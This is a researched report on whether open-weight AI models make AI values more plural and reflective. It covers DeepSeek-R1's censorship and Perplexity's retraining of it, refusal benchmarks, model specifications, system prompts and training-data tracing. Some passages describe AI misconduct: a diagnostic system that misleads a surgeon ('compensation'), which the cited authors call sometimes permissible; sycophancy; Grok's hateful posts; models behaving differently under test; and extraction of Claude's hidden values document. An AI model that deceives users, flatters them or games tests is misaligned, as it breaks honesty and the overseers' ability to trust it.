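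The main analysis used two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

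The average preference in every country was near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. Twenty-one leading models, both open and commercial, answered the same prompts in their own words. Their English answers were almost entirely in the secular, self-expression corner, a range that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

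The researchers wrote the answers to bring out differences in values, so the study probably overstates how often such differences matter in ordinary use. GPT-4o also classified the models' answers, and it matched the human labels only 80–91% of the time on the answers the researchers could check. Still, the first premise looks safe. The study also complicates the hope that each nation will have its own model, because people in the same country disagree so much. The open models in the sample leaned the same way as the closed ones, so any variety that open weights produce has to come from people changing them.

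### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

The best-known attempt to replace a model's values began within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release. R1 would not discuss many subjects that the Chinese government censors. This behaviour was in the weights, so it persisted when people ran the model on their own computers. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reported that the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version on February 18, 2025. Perplexity named it R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

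The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that Perplexity's team identified about 300 censored subjects and used them to build a program that detects prompts likely to trigger censorship. The team used this program to collect 40,000 such prompts in several languages, then trained R1 on factual answers. In an example from eWeek, someone asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan, while R1 1776, the retrained version, analysed the risks, including Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

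Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, reports tests on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, assessed by human and automated judges, and no loss of reasoning or mathematical ability. Two groups of outside researchers then checked the censorship claim and got more complicated results.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and other models answered. R1 gave a stock reply favouring the Chinese government in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in the other 2.7%. R1 1776, the retrained version, showed no censorship on any of them. For 600 of the prompts, the researchers compared its answers with those the original R1 gave after they bypassed its censorship. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the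 1989 Tiananmen protests. The original R1 evidently contained a good deal of information that its censorship held back, and the retraining seems to have made the model more likely to answer without making it more reliable.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for refusals without a fixed list of questions. They had a model name topics it would avoid, checked whether it refused them, and used each confirmed topic to find others. They applied this method to a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model refused none of the sensitive political topics. When they compressed it to eight bits per weight, a routine way to cut running costs, it refused ten clusters of topics, including human rights and Taiwan. Perplexity had tested the full-precision model but was selling access to the compressed one. It fixed the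 problem by April 8, 2025, after the researchers' findings.

The second premise therefore holds, with qualifications. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask over a neutral core nor a fixed essence of the model, a description that fits both sets of tests. Outsiders can change a model's values, but an old value may persist in contexts nobody thought to test.

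It is less clear that R1 1776 made AI more plural. Naseh and colleagues measured bias partly by checking which model's answers were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. The original R1 came closer in about 70% of cases, but the standard was one American company's model. Perplexity similarly aimed to make a Chinese model answer questions that American models already answered. This helps anyone who wants R1's abilities without Beijing's restrictions, but it makes a Chinese model more like its American rivals and so adds little to the range of outlooks available.

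Retraining can also narrow what a model will say, so a government that wants a compliant model can use open weights as easily as a company that wants a candid one. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored examples about Taiwan to a small Qwen model's fine-tuning data, and the resulting model gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

### Who has the means

Nous Research, an American company that grew out of an online collective, has published Hermes, one of the longest-running families of adapted models. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists 71,616 hours of computing time on Nvidia's B200 chips for the version with 405 billion weights, and 4,454 hours for the version with 14 billion. At $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $215,000 and $13,000. Nous also had to produce a training set of some five million examples.

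A large charity or a small government could pay this. A parish or village council would need something cheaper, such as fine-tuning a small model with a low-rank method. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, puts some hope in such methods, imagining a coalition of doctors who adapt a model to give sound information about vaccines, or a government that runs one to answer questions about voting. Peter concedes that pretraining data already shapes much of what a model says, and that serving a large public takes expensive infrastructure.

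Switzerland went further and built a model from scratch. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, credits a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and work by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. The team released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with the data and code. About 40% of the pretraining text was in languages other than English, and the acknowledgements thank Lia Rumantscha, the organisation that promotes Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. A public body can therefore choose its model's training data as well as its behaviour. But including more languages does not by itself make a model's values more varied. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested still leaned secular when they answered in French and Italian, though less strongly.

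Many people alter open models. Hugging Face hosted about 1.9 million models by the summer of 2025, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the users. Most of their work is unrelated to values. They compress models, repackage them for particular software, or build add-ons that give an image generator a particular style. The account with the largest share of downloads among models less than a year old, at 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. After the discovery about R1 1776, one can't assume that repackaging leaves a model's values unchanged, but any change would be accidental.

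### Whether the adapted models really differ

Hermes is the clearest attempt to build a model around the user's values. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) says the model was trained to follow instructions "exactly and neutrally", whereas commercial models may refuse on moral grounds, and that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". Nous's chief executive, Jeffrey Quesnelle, holds that the user, not the company, should decide a model's values and personality, according to TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, an AI-generated, human-reviewed summary of an interview. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, Nous wants steerability with as few limits as possible.

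Nous measured this with 166 prompts in 32 categories that commonly lead to refusals, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, where refusals raise the score.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, with reasoning | Open | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 28.1 |
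| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 5.6 |

Nous was evaluating its own model, but the pattern is still useful. Hermes 4 scores far above Llama 3.1, the model it started from, so fine-tuning changed its behaviour a great deal. Whether a model is open or closed explains little of the other differences in scores. xAI's closed model comes second and OpenAI's open model comes last, presumably because each company wanted its model to behave that way. Refusals are also a limited measure of values, since a model could answer every prompt in the table and still show the same secular, individualist outlook in every answer.

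Hermes also shows how much adapted models have in common. Its larger versions are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3, and Teknium and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write some of the training answers. Training on another model's answers can pass on its traits. Rager and colleagues examined the 70-billion-weight version of R1, which is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and found that it refused political topics that the original Llama discussed freely.

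Researchers have begun to map these family relations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) draws family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including one in which a single IBM model has 146 derivatives. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) extends this work to February 2026. It infers each model's parentage from several fields because developers often leave some blank. A derivative with no recorded parent looks like an original, so these maps probably understate how closely the models are related.

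Open models as a whole descend from more than two or three base models. When Longpre and colleagues credited each download to the maker of the underlying base model, the share held by developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half. But that count includes image, speech and classification models, where small developers are strong. Among language models adapted for people's values or culture, the same few base models recur: Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and, for six national projects, Mistral.

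Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that base models hardly differ, even across companies. If they are right, common ancestry matters more. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as requests for a slogan or a story idea, and put 100 of them to more than 70 open and closed models, 50 times each. A separate program represented each answer's meaning as a list of numbers, which they used to score the similarity of two answers from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, which has open weights, and GPT-4o, which does not, scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe an iPhone case.

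Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker than it looks. The original study compared its results with random pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request are more alike than that because they share a subject and a format. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. This median is close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, so it is unknown how far models fall short of human variety.

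The reanalysis also includes a comparison between open and closed models. Jiang and colleagues had featured a request for a metaphor involving time, and 90.2% of the answers they shared from 43 open-weight models compared time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues put a nearly identical request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Part of the difference arises because some of the newer models offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. The models' ages also differ, so the comparison does not prove that closed models are more inventive, but it gives no support to the idea that open ones are.

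The survey by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence about values than metaphors are. Post-training plausibly explains why models from different makers end up with similar outlooks. A base model picks up some of the range of opinion among the people who wrote its training text. Post-training then pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer on average, and treats disagreement between raters as noise.

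Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions, before and after post-training, with those of real populations. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. After post-training, the distance between Llama 2 13B and Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance rose in nearly every comparison. Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart, so even before post-training, the models were further from either public than the two publics were from each other.

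Open release has an advantage here because several open developers publish their base models, while companies that sell chatbots rarely let customers use theirs. A community can start from a base model, which retains more of the original variety of values, and do its own post-training. But most people who adapt models start from the finished chatbot because it is far less work, and they inherit its narrower range of values.

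### Whether people use them

Use is even more uneven than supply. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which cut the number from 1.88 million to 851,000. The million or so excluded models accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads, while 2,875 models accounted for almost half. Automated software inflates the figures for some old models, but a great many adapted models clearly have hardly any users.

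Perplexity's page for R1 1776 showed 57,030 downloads in a month and 11 further fine-tuned versions. That is a lot for a model with 671 billion weights, and one download can serve thousands of people if a company hosts the model. It is still tiny beside ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Companies and developers choose the popular open models mainly because they are cheap and good at coding, so a company that picks Qwen to process invoices is not expressing a view about Chinese or any other values.

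On present evidence, open weights allow developers to build models with different values, and a few have done so, but the models most people use have not become noticeably more varied as a result. Supporters can fairly answer that the technology is young and that a model with few users may matter a great deal to a minority. Romansh speakers, for example, are a small market, and a public model may be the only one whose developers make an effort to support their language.

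### Steerable values from closed providers

A closed provider can also offer a range of outlooks without retraining anything. Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested could express traditional and survival values but seldom did so by default. When they sampled four answers in the usual way, on average 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. When they instead asked a model to write four responses at once that represented "diverse values", without saying which values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. Sets that a single model produced in this way also worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models for teaching a model different preferences. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

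This is a serious objection to the argument for openness. If one good instruction to one model yields more variety than a collection of 21 models, the number of models may matter less than how companies set them up. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer such settings to everyone now, and far more people would encounter them than download models.

Defenders of open weights reply that the provider of a closed model decides which outlooks to offer, and can remove one, as OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The provider can also bias the default. Peter cites reports from July 2025 that Grok looked up posts by Elon Musk, who owned the company that made it, before answering certain controversial questions. Users of a closed service have little protection against this except to leave. Jiang and colleagues point out that prompting also puts the work on users, who must know that the default is narrow before they think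 to ask for something else. This objection applies at least as much to downloadable models, which take more work to use.

Publishing data may do more for pluralism than publishing weights. Zhang and colleagues showed that common training methods could not learn people's differing values from existing preference datasets, because the answers people chose between were too similar. For example, religious people cannot show a preference for religious answers if every option is secular. So they used the "diverse values" technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Any developer can train on it, so a closed model trained on this data could carry more varied values than an open model trained without it.

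### Adapting to bad values

Some values communities hold are prejudices. An organisation that adapts a model to a belief in racial superiority adds to the variety of AI systems, but few people would count that as a gain. Each definition in Sorensen and colleagues allows limits on what a model may express, but somebody has to set those limits, and the original developer cannot enforce them once the weights are public.

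A system that only partly adapts to its user creates a less obvious problem, which Swaminathan and Danks (2024), in *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation*, call compensation. Their example is a surgeon who uses a diagnostic system and likes to perform interesting operations, so she tends to judge patients sicker than they are. The system is rewarded when the final diagnosis is accurate. If she adds two points to whatever severity score it gives her, the system does best to adapt by misleading her, reporting 4 for a patient whose true score is 6 so that she arrives at 6.

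The same thing can happen whenever a system learns from a goal that its user does not fully share. Learning the user's own goals reduces the problem, but such learning is always partial and noisy, so it is unlikely to remove it. Swaminathan and Danks think compensation is sometimes permissible, and give conditions that together would be enough:

- There is good evidence that the user's values harm someone.
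- The people at risk would reasonably consent to the compensation if they knew of it in advance.
- The outside goal matters much more than the user's, and is achievable.
- The system compensates no more than it needs to.
- It works to limit the side effects.

The patient's interest in a correct diagnosis plausibly meets these. They also warn that a frustrated user may push harder, making the system compensate more, and that a user who finds out what is happening may stop trusting the system.

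Open weights let the organisation using a model choose its goal. A hospital that trains its own copy can decide what to reward and tell its surgeons. With a closed service, the provider decides, and customers may never learn what it chose. But a hospital with open weights could also reward the model for agreeing with surgeons, which would leave their mistakes uncorrected. If the closed model had been compensating for those mistakes without telling the surgeons, removing that compensation would also remove a protection for patients, unless the hospital added another check.

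### Institutions as well as downloads

When a "community" adapts a model, in practice a few people with technical skill choose the examples, and the others may have no say. The Catholic Church, a national medical association and a city council all have procedures for settling what they stand for, even if members dislike the results. Most groups of people who share a language or a way of life have no such procedures, so giving them a model's weights does not settle whose version of their values should go into the training data.

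Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, sketches what the missing institutions might look like. Communities would write and maintain "value profiles" that software can read, covering duties and rights as well as preferences. A profile might require, for example, that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. People could belong to several communities and choose which profiles apply in which situation, and a dissatisfied minority could split off with a modified profile. A set of fixed rules, based on human rights and existing law, would take precedence over all the profiles and would need democratic approval.

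This is only a proposal, and Mayer warns that communities might become "value silos" cut off from one another, rich groups might drown out marginal ones, and most people might find the profiles too much trouble to manage. Enforcement is a further difficulty, particularly for open weights, because the scheme relies on the application to apply the fixed rules and on independent bodies to audit the platforms that run it. A hosting company can do its part whether the model is open or closed, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home can use a community's profile and leave out the accompanying rules.

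## Reflectiveness: whether built-in values can be examined and questioned

Even if people could choose among many models with different values, they might not know what values a given model has, or be able to argue with them. "Reflectiveness" is a convenient name for this further quality, but the word has no settled meaning in discussions of AI. It can refer to at least three things:

- Reflection by the model: the model weighs considerations for and against an answer, and the reasons it states are the ones that produced the answer.
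- Reflection by the user: using the model helps people examine their own values, notice conflicts between them and perhaps change their minds.
- Reflection by the public: people outside the company can see which values the developer built in, dispute them and get them changed.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her elderly mother into a care home. A model that reflects would weigh the mother's wishes against her safety and the daughter's own life, and say which consideration decided its answer. A model could help the daughter reflect by asking why she once promised never to do this. The public could reflect on the model's values if outsiders could find out that the developer had trained it to favour personal independence over family duty, and could object. Each of these kinds of reflection can happen without the others.

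Mirroring, in which a model returns the user's own opinion in better prose, is different from all of them. If the daughter has half decided on the care home and feels guilty, a mirroring model will tell her that she has done enough. That may be true, but it doesn't help her find out whether she believes it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling users what they want to hear. A model adapted closely to one person's views is especially prone to it, so customisation can reduce reflection.

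### What closed developers publish about values

Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude to read. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith try to explain each rule they give, because they want Claude to understand the reasons and ideally agree with them. As an example of a rule taught without reasons, they describe a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. The model might follow the rule even when it didn't help the person, and might generalise that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic offers this as a rationale based on its understanding of how training works, not as an experimental result. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues also describe the 84-page text as a discussion with Claude about the reasons for its values.

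Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may question the priority placed on human oversight but should not undermine that oversight, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires doing so. The argument is that training is unreliable, and a model with flawed values would use those same values to judge whether they were flawed.

OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that settles which instructions take priority when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. A few hard rules apply to everyone, and the rest are defaults that users and developers can change. The company says a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or intended, and that it has made many changes in response to public feedback.

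In one exercise, OpenAI asked members of the public to judge model answers and compared their preferences with those of a model that ranked the answers by the Model Spec. OpenAI reports that the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting changes. The exercise let the public question the model's values only in a limited way, since OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. But a change OpenAI accepts reaches far more people than a retrained open model does.

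Publication also depends on the company's goodwill. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Willison recounts how, late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values that was not in its system prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training, and the company published the full constitution on January 21, 2026. Outsiders can evidently extract some of a closed model's intended values by asking, but in this case they needed Anthropic to confirm that the text was genuine. The episode also illustrates why it is hard to judge whether a model is reflecting on its values, since a model that has memorised the reasons for them can recite those reasons without using them in its decisions.

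### Checking behaviour against the document

Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended. Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target that is usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow their developers' stated rules, without access to the closed models' weights. The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each, and gave the 2,360 prompts to 16 models. For the main measure, each company's model judged whether its own answers complied with that company's document. The researchers considered this a minimum standard, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76%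 and Google 64%.

Google's low score may mean little because it was based on a 2022 set of rules for a research chatbot called Sparrow. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models. Some failures were also due to the test itself. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should give generic safety advice in an emergency and say it is not an expert, so the judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, even though those answers could have saved someone's life.

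OpenAI has since published its own test, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It uses 596 short conversations covering every section of the Model Spec that concerns text. In one, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The model passes only if it replies with one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

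GPT-5 scored highest, but it also did the grading and helped write the prompts, so the test may favour it. Some of the older models' failures occurred because OpenAI changed the rules after training them. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, which give a rule that rarely applies the same weight as one that matters in every conversation.

Outsiders can therefore check much of a closed model's behaviour, but such tests can miss problems. Chan points out that safeguards can weaken in extremely long conversations, that users may not notice when a model manipulates them, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. A developer is also unlikely to disclose an objectionable aim, such as secret loyalty to its owner, in a public document. And pressure to score well could lead companies to write vaguer documents.

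Open weights would also let auditors know exactly which version of a model they are testing. Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence that providers may serve compressed versions without telling customers, so an auditor otherwise cannot be certain which version answered. But most developers of open-weight models have published no specification to test their models against. Ahmed and colleagues tested models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and had to measure them against other companies' rules. When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specifications. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, would be an obvious candidate for testing against its developer's own specification, but Guo and Wolfe report results only for models that OpenAI hosts.

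A published document may also omit the models that matter most. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that a company could start keeping its real specification secret without breaking any promise, unless it has committed to publishing all of it in future. A company could also write different rules for a more powerful model used internally for research or lobbying. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

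### System prompts

xAI, the maker of Grok, keeps some of Grok's system prompts in a public repository that records every edit. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, used it to follow one week in July 2025, when Grok was producing racist and hateful posts. On July 9 xAI deleted an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On July 12 it added a similar one. On July 15 it told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Anthropic's published prompts allow the same kind of comparison. Within months, they went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content altogether.

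These records let the public see a company change its mind, but they do not prove that the published prompt is the one running. xAI blamed the July incident on unauthorised changes to the prompt, and Chan notes that xAI's August 2025 risk framework still described no measures to prevent them. One remedy he discusses is hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip computes a short digital fingerprint of the prompt it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint of the published text and check whether it matches. The method may slow the service, and Chan presents it as something developers could commit to in future.

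People who run an open-weight model themselves have no hidden prompt to verify, but many people use such models through another company's app. That company can hide its prompt as OpenAI can, and its customers may not know which model they are using.

Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people about system prompts, after analysing 1,309 official, leaked and user-written ones. They found that 89% wanted some transparency, though only 27% wanted to see the full prompt and 23% preferred a summary. Most of those who wanted transparency, and 73% of the whole sample, thought that publishing prompts carried a valid security risk. While 79% liked the idea of some form of control, only 8% wanted to edit the prompt without restriction. Most preferred structured options such as setting preferences or choosing from presets.

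The sample was small and unusually engaged with AI, so the wider public might care less. About 44% used AI at least daily, and only 12% had been unaware that system prompts existed. Publishing full prompts can still be useful despite the low demand for them, because a few journalists and researchers can read them on behalf of everyone else.

### Visible reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers can show users all of it, a summary or nothing. Ai2 advertises Olmo 3-Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, as a model whose reasoning anyone can inspect and connect to its training.

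A model's written reasoning may not be direct evidence of reflection, because the model might have produced a justification for any answer it gave. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) acknowledges complaints that models' stated reasoning can differ sharply from the process that generated the answer.

Open weights make it easier to test whether a model's stated reasoning about its values affects its replies. Suppose a user shows a model a weak novel, and the model writes in its reasoning that honesty matters more than sparing the writer's feelings. A researcher can delete that sentence, let the model continue from the edited text a hundred times, and compare the replies with a hundred from the original. If the model is just as frank without the sentence, the stated reason probably had little effect. With downloaded weights, the researcher controls all the text that the model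 continues from and can also examine its internal computations. A hosted service may allow neither. Open weights therefore help outsiders study whether a model reflects, although they don't make the model more reflective.

### From an answer back to the training data

Fully open models let people search for where an answer came from, which they cannot do with a value document or the weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with the model's entire training data, which for the largest Olmo 2 model came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

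The tool can search this much text in seconds because it uses an index sorted in advance. The index lists every position in the data, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The tool can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, much as one finds a name in a telephone directory. For 4.6 trillion entries, that takes about $\log_2(4.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42$ steps. The tool uses these searches to find the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the data.

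Most of these matches are trivial, so the tool scores each passage by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens:

$$P(s) = \prod_{i} p(t_i)$$

Here $p(t_i)$ is the share of the training data made up by token $t_i$. Long passages with unusual words score lowest, and the tool keeps only these, at most one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation. Processing an answer of average length, 458 tokens, took about four and a half seconds. When a model claimed that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, users could open the web pages containing the same words and judge how reliable those pages were.

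Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Many of the documents are also not very relevant. GPT-4o gave the first one shown an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. Willison tried the tool with Olmo 3 and found that the documents it returned did not look relevant to the answer.

Word-for-word matching is particularly weak for values, because people express the same value in many different ways. A model's preference for independence over family duty, for example, could come from thousands of novels and advice columns that share no distinctive phrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the effect of changed wording on computer code by renaming variables and functions, then searching for the original code. OLMoTrace, which matches word for word, did well on fragments of seven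 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results.

Influence functions address causes more directly. They estimate how a model's answer would change if training had given slightly more weight to one document:

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla \ell(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

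In this formula, $\ell(q)$ is the loss on an answer $q$, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, and $\ell(z)$ is the loss on a training document $z$. Each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises that loss fastest, and the matrix $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A negative result means that counting the document more heavily in training would have made the answer more probable. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, or about $10^{21}$ entries for a model with 32 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. Liu and colleagues considered the method too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

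Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech have applied influence functions to Olmo's open data. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), they wanted to know where a model's social reasoning comes from, including how it judges everyday moral choices. Adding up the estimated influence of many documents indicates which kinds of text shaped the model's answers. This is the closest that outsiders have come to examining why a model holds a value, and they could not do it with Claude or Kimi because the training data for those models is private.

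Liu and colleagues say that any company with access to its model's full training data could run their tool, so OpenAI could offer tracing for ChatGPT without publishing its data. Users would then have to trust that the company had not left embarrassing documents out of the index.

### Designs that make users think

How a system talks to people largely determines whether it helps them examine themselves. *Value Reflection* (Lee and Law, 2023) draws on a five-level scale of reflection by the researchers Fleck and Fitzpatrick. The example in the table is a man who has stopped phoning his father.

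| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, description | Records what happened | "I haven't called him this month." |
| R1, reflective description | Gives reasons | "I was busy, and the calls tire me." |
| R2, dialogic reflection | Considers other perspectives | "To him it must look as if I don't care." |
| R3, transformative reflection | Rethinks an assumption or a habit | "I say family comes first, but I plan my week around work." |
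| R4, critical reflection | Questions the wider social and moral setting | "Why does my profession admire people who are never off duty?" |

Software can support the lowest level of reflection by keeping a record and the next by asking why. The higher levels are harder to prompt. For reflection on values, Lee and Law suggest three questions from research on adult education: what are my values, how did they form, and why do they matter? They advise asking these questions about a concrete situation, because people struggle to say anything useful about their values in general.

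They tried such questions in a study of a climate change documentary. Before watching, some participants described their views and where these came from. Afterwards they picked moments from the film and considered whether these had changed their values. Two weeks later, those who had reflected more deeply reported significantly more changes in behaviour, such as buying less meat. The evidence is suggestive at best, since participants reported their own behaviour and those willing to reflect deeply may have been readier to change anyway. A human researcher asked the questions, so the study did not test whether a chatbot would have the same effect.

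Lang proposes a more demanding kind of adviser. It would keep two descriptions of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become, and try to narrow the gap. This becomes difficult when the user rejects its advice. Suppose a vegetarian asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host, then responds to the adviser's answer by saying she no longer cares about vegetarianism. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse for giving in to temptation. The adviser will indulge her excuses if it always accepts what she says, but it will stop her from growing if it holds her to her old values.

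Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out the discrepancy and asks the user for reasons, and must be able to give its own reasons for doubting the user. A sudden, drastic change needs more defence than a small, well-explained one, but the user still makes the decision. This is a philosophical argument that nobody has yet tested on users. It assumes that the adviser can tell a sincere change of mind from an excuse, which close friends often cannot do.

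Existing products tend to do more of the thinking for the user. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six journaling and mental health apps. One of them, Mindsera, summarises an entry as soon as the user has written it and may report a mood of "25% stress and 75% frustration". The paper concludes that too much automation can erode people's ability to interpret their own lives. In its survey of 20 users, 16 always or mostly wanted to start the reflection themselves, and 13 disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. But all 20 found it helpful when AI expanded on an entry with questions or interpretations, and 15 found summaries helpful.

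The survey shows what a few users dislike. It did not measure whether their capacity for reflection declined and had no comparison group who journaled without AI, so the claim about eroding agency is plausible but unproven.

Some companies regard unrequested challenges as a fault. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A compliant answer supplies the plan, and an answer that begins with ethical questions is a violation. There is good reason for this, because few people want a lecture from software, and a company that decided when its customers needed one would have a great deal of moral influence. But it also means that users of such a product will mostly encounter challenges only when they ask for them. Anthropic's constitution also warns against moralising, but says that Claude should encourage only the kind of reliance on itself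 that a person "would endorse on reflection".

None of these designs needs open weights, but openness might help with privacy. Lang's adviser could draw on search history, purchases and data from wearable devices, which many people would not want to send to a company. With an open model running on the user's own computer, this data could stay there. Nine of Kim and colleagues' 20 respondents said open-source or verifiable technology would increase their trust in a journaling tool, although 16 named privacy. People who trust a tool may write more honestly in it, but they may also question its interpretations less.

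### Whether openness makes AI more reflective

Supporters of open release argue that if outsiders can examine more of a model, they can learn what values it has and why, and correct the ones they object to. Supporters may also expect people who can inspect and alter their AI to use it more thoughtfully.

The first step holds for fully open models such as Olmo 3, and partly for those with only open weights. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour well, but tracing methods give them only candidate sources or rough estimates of influence, and value documents often show mainly what the developer intended. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 showed that outsiders can also correct a model, though the correction only reaches people who use the retrained copy.

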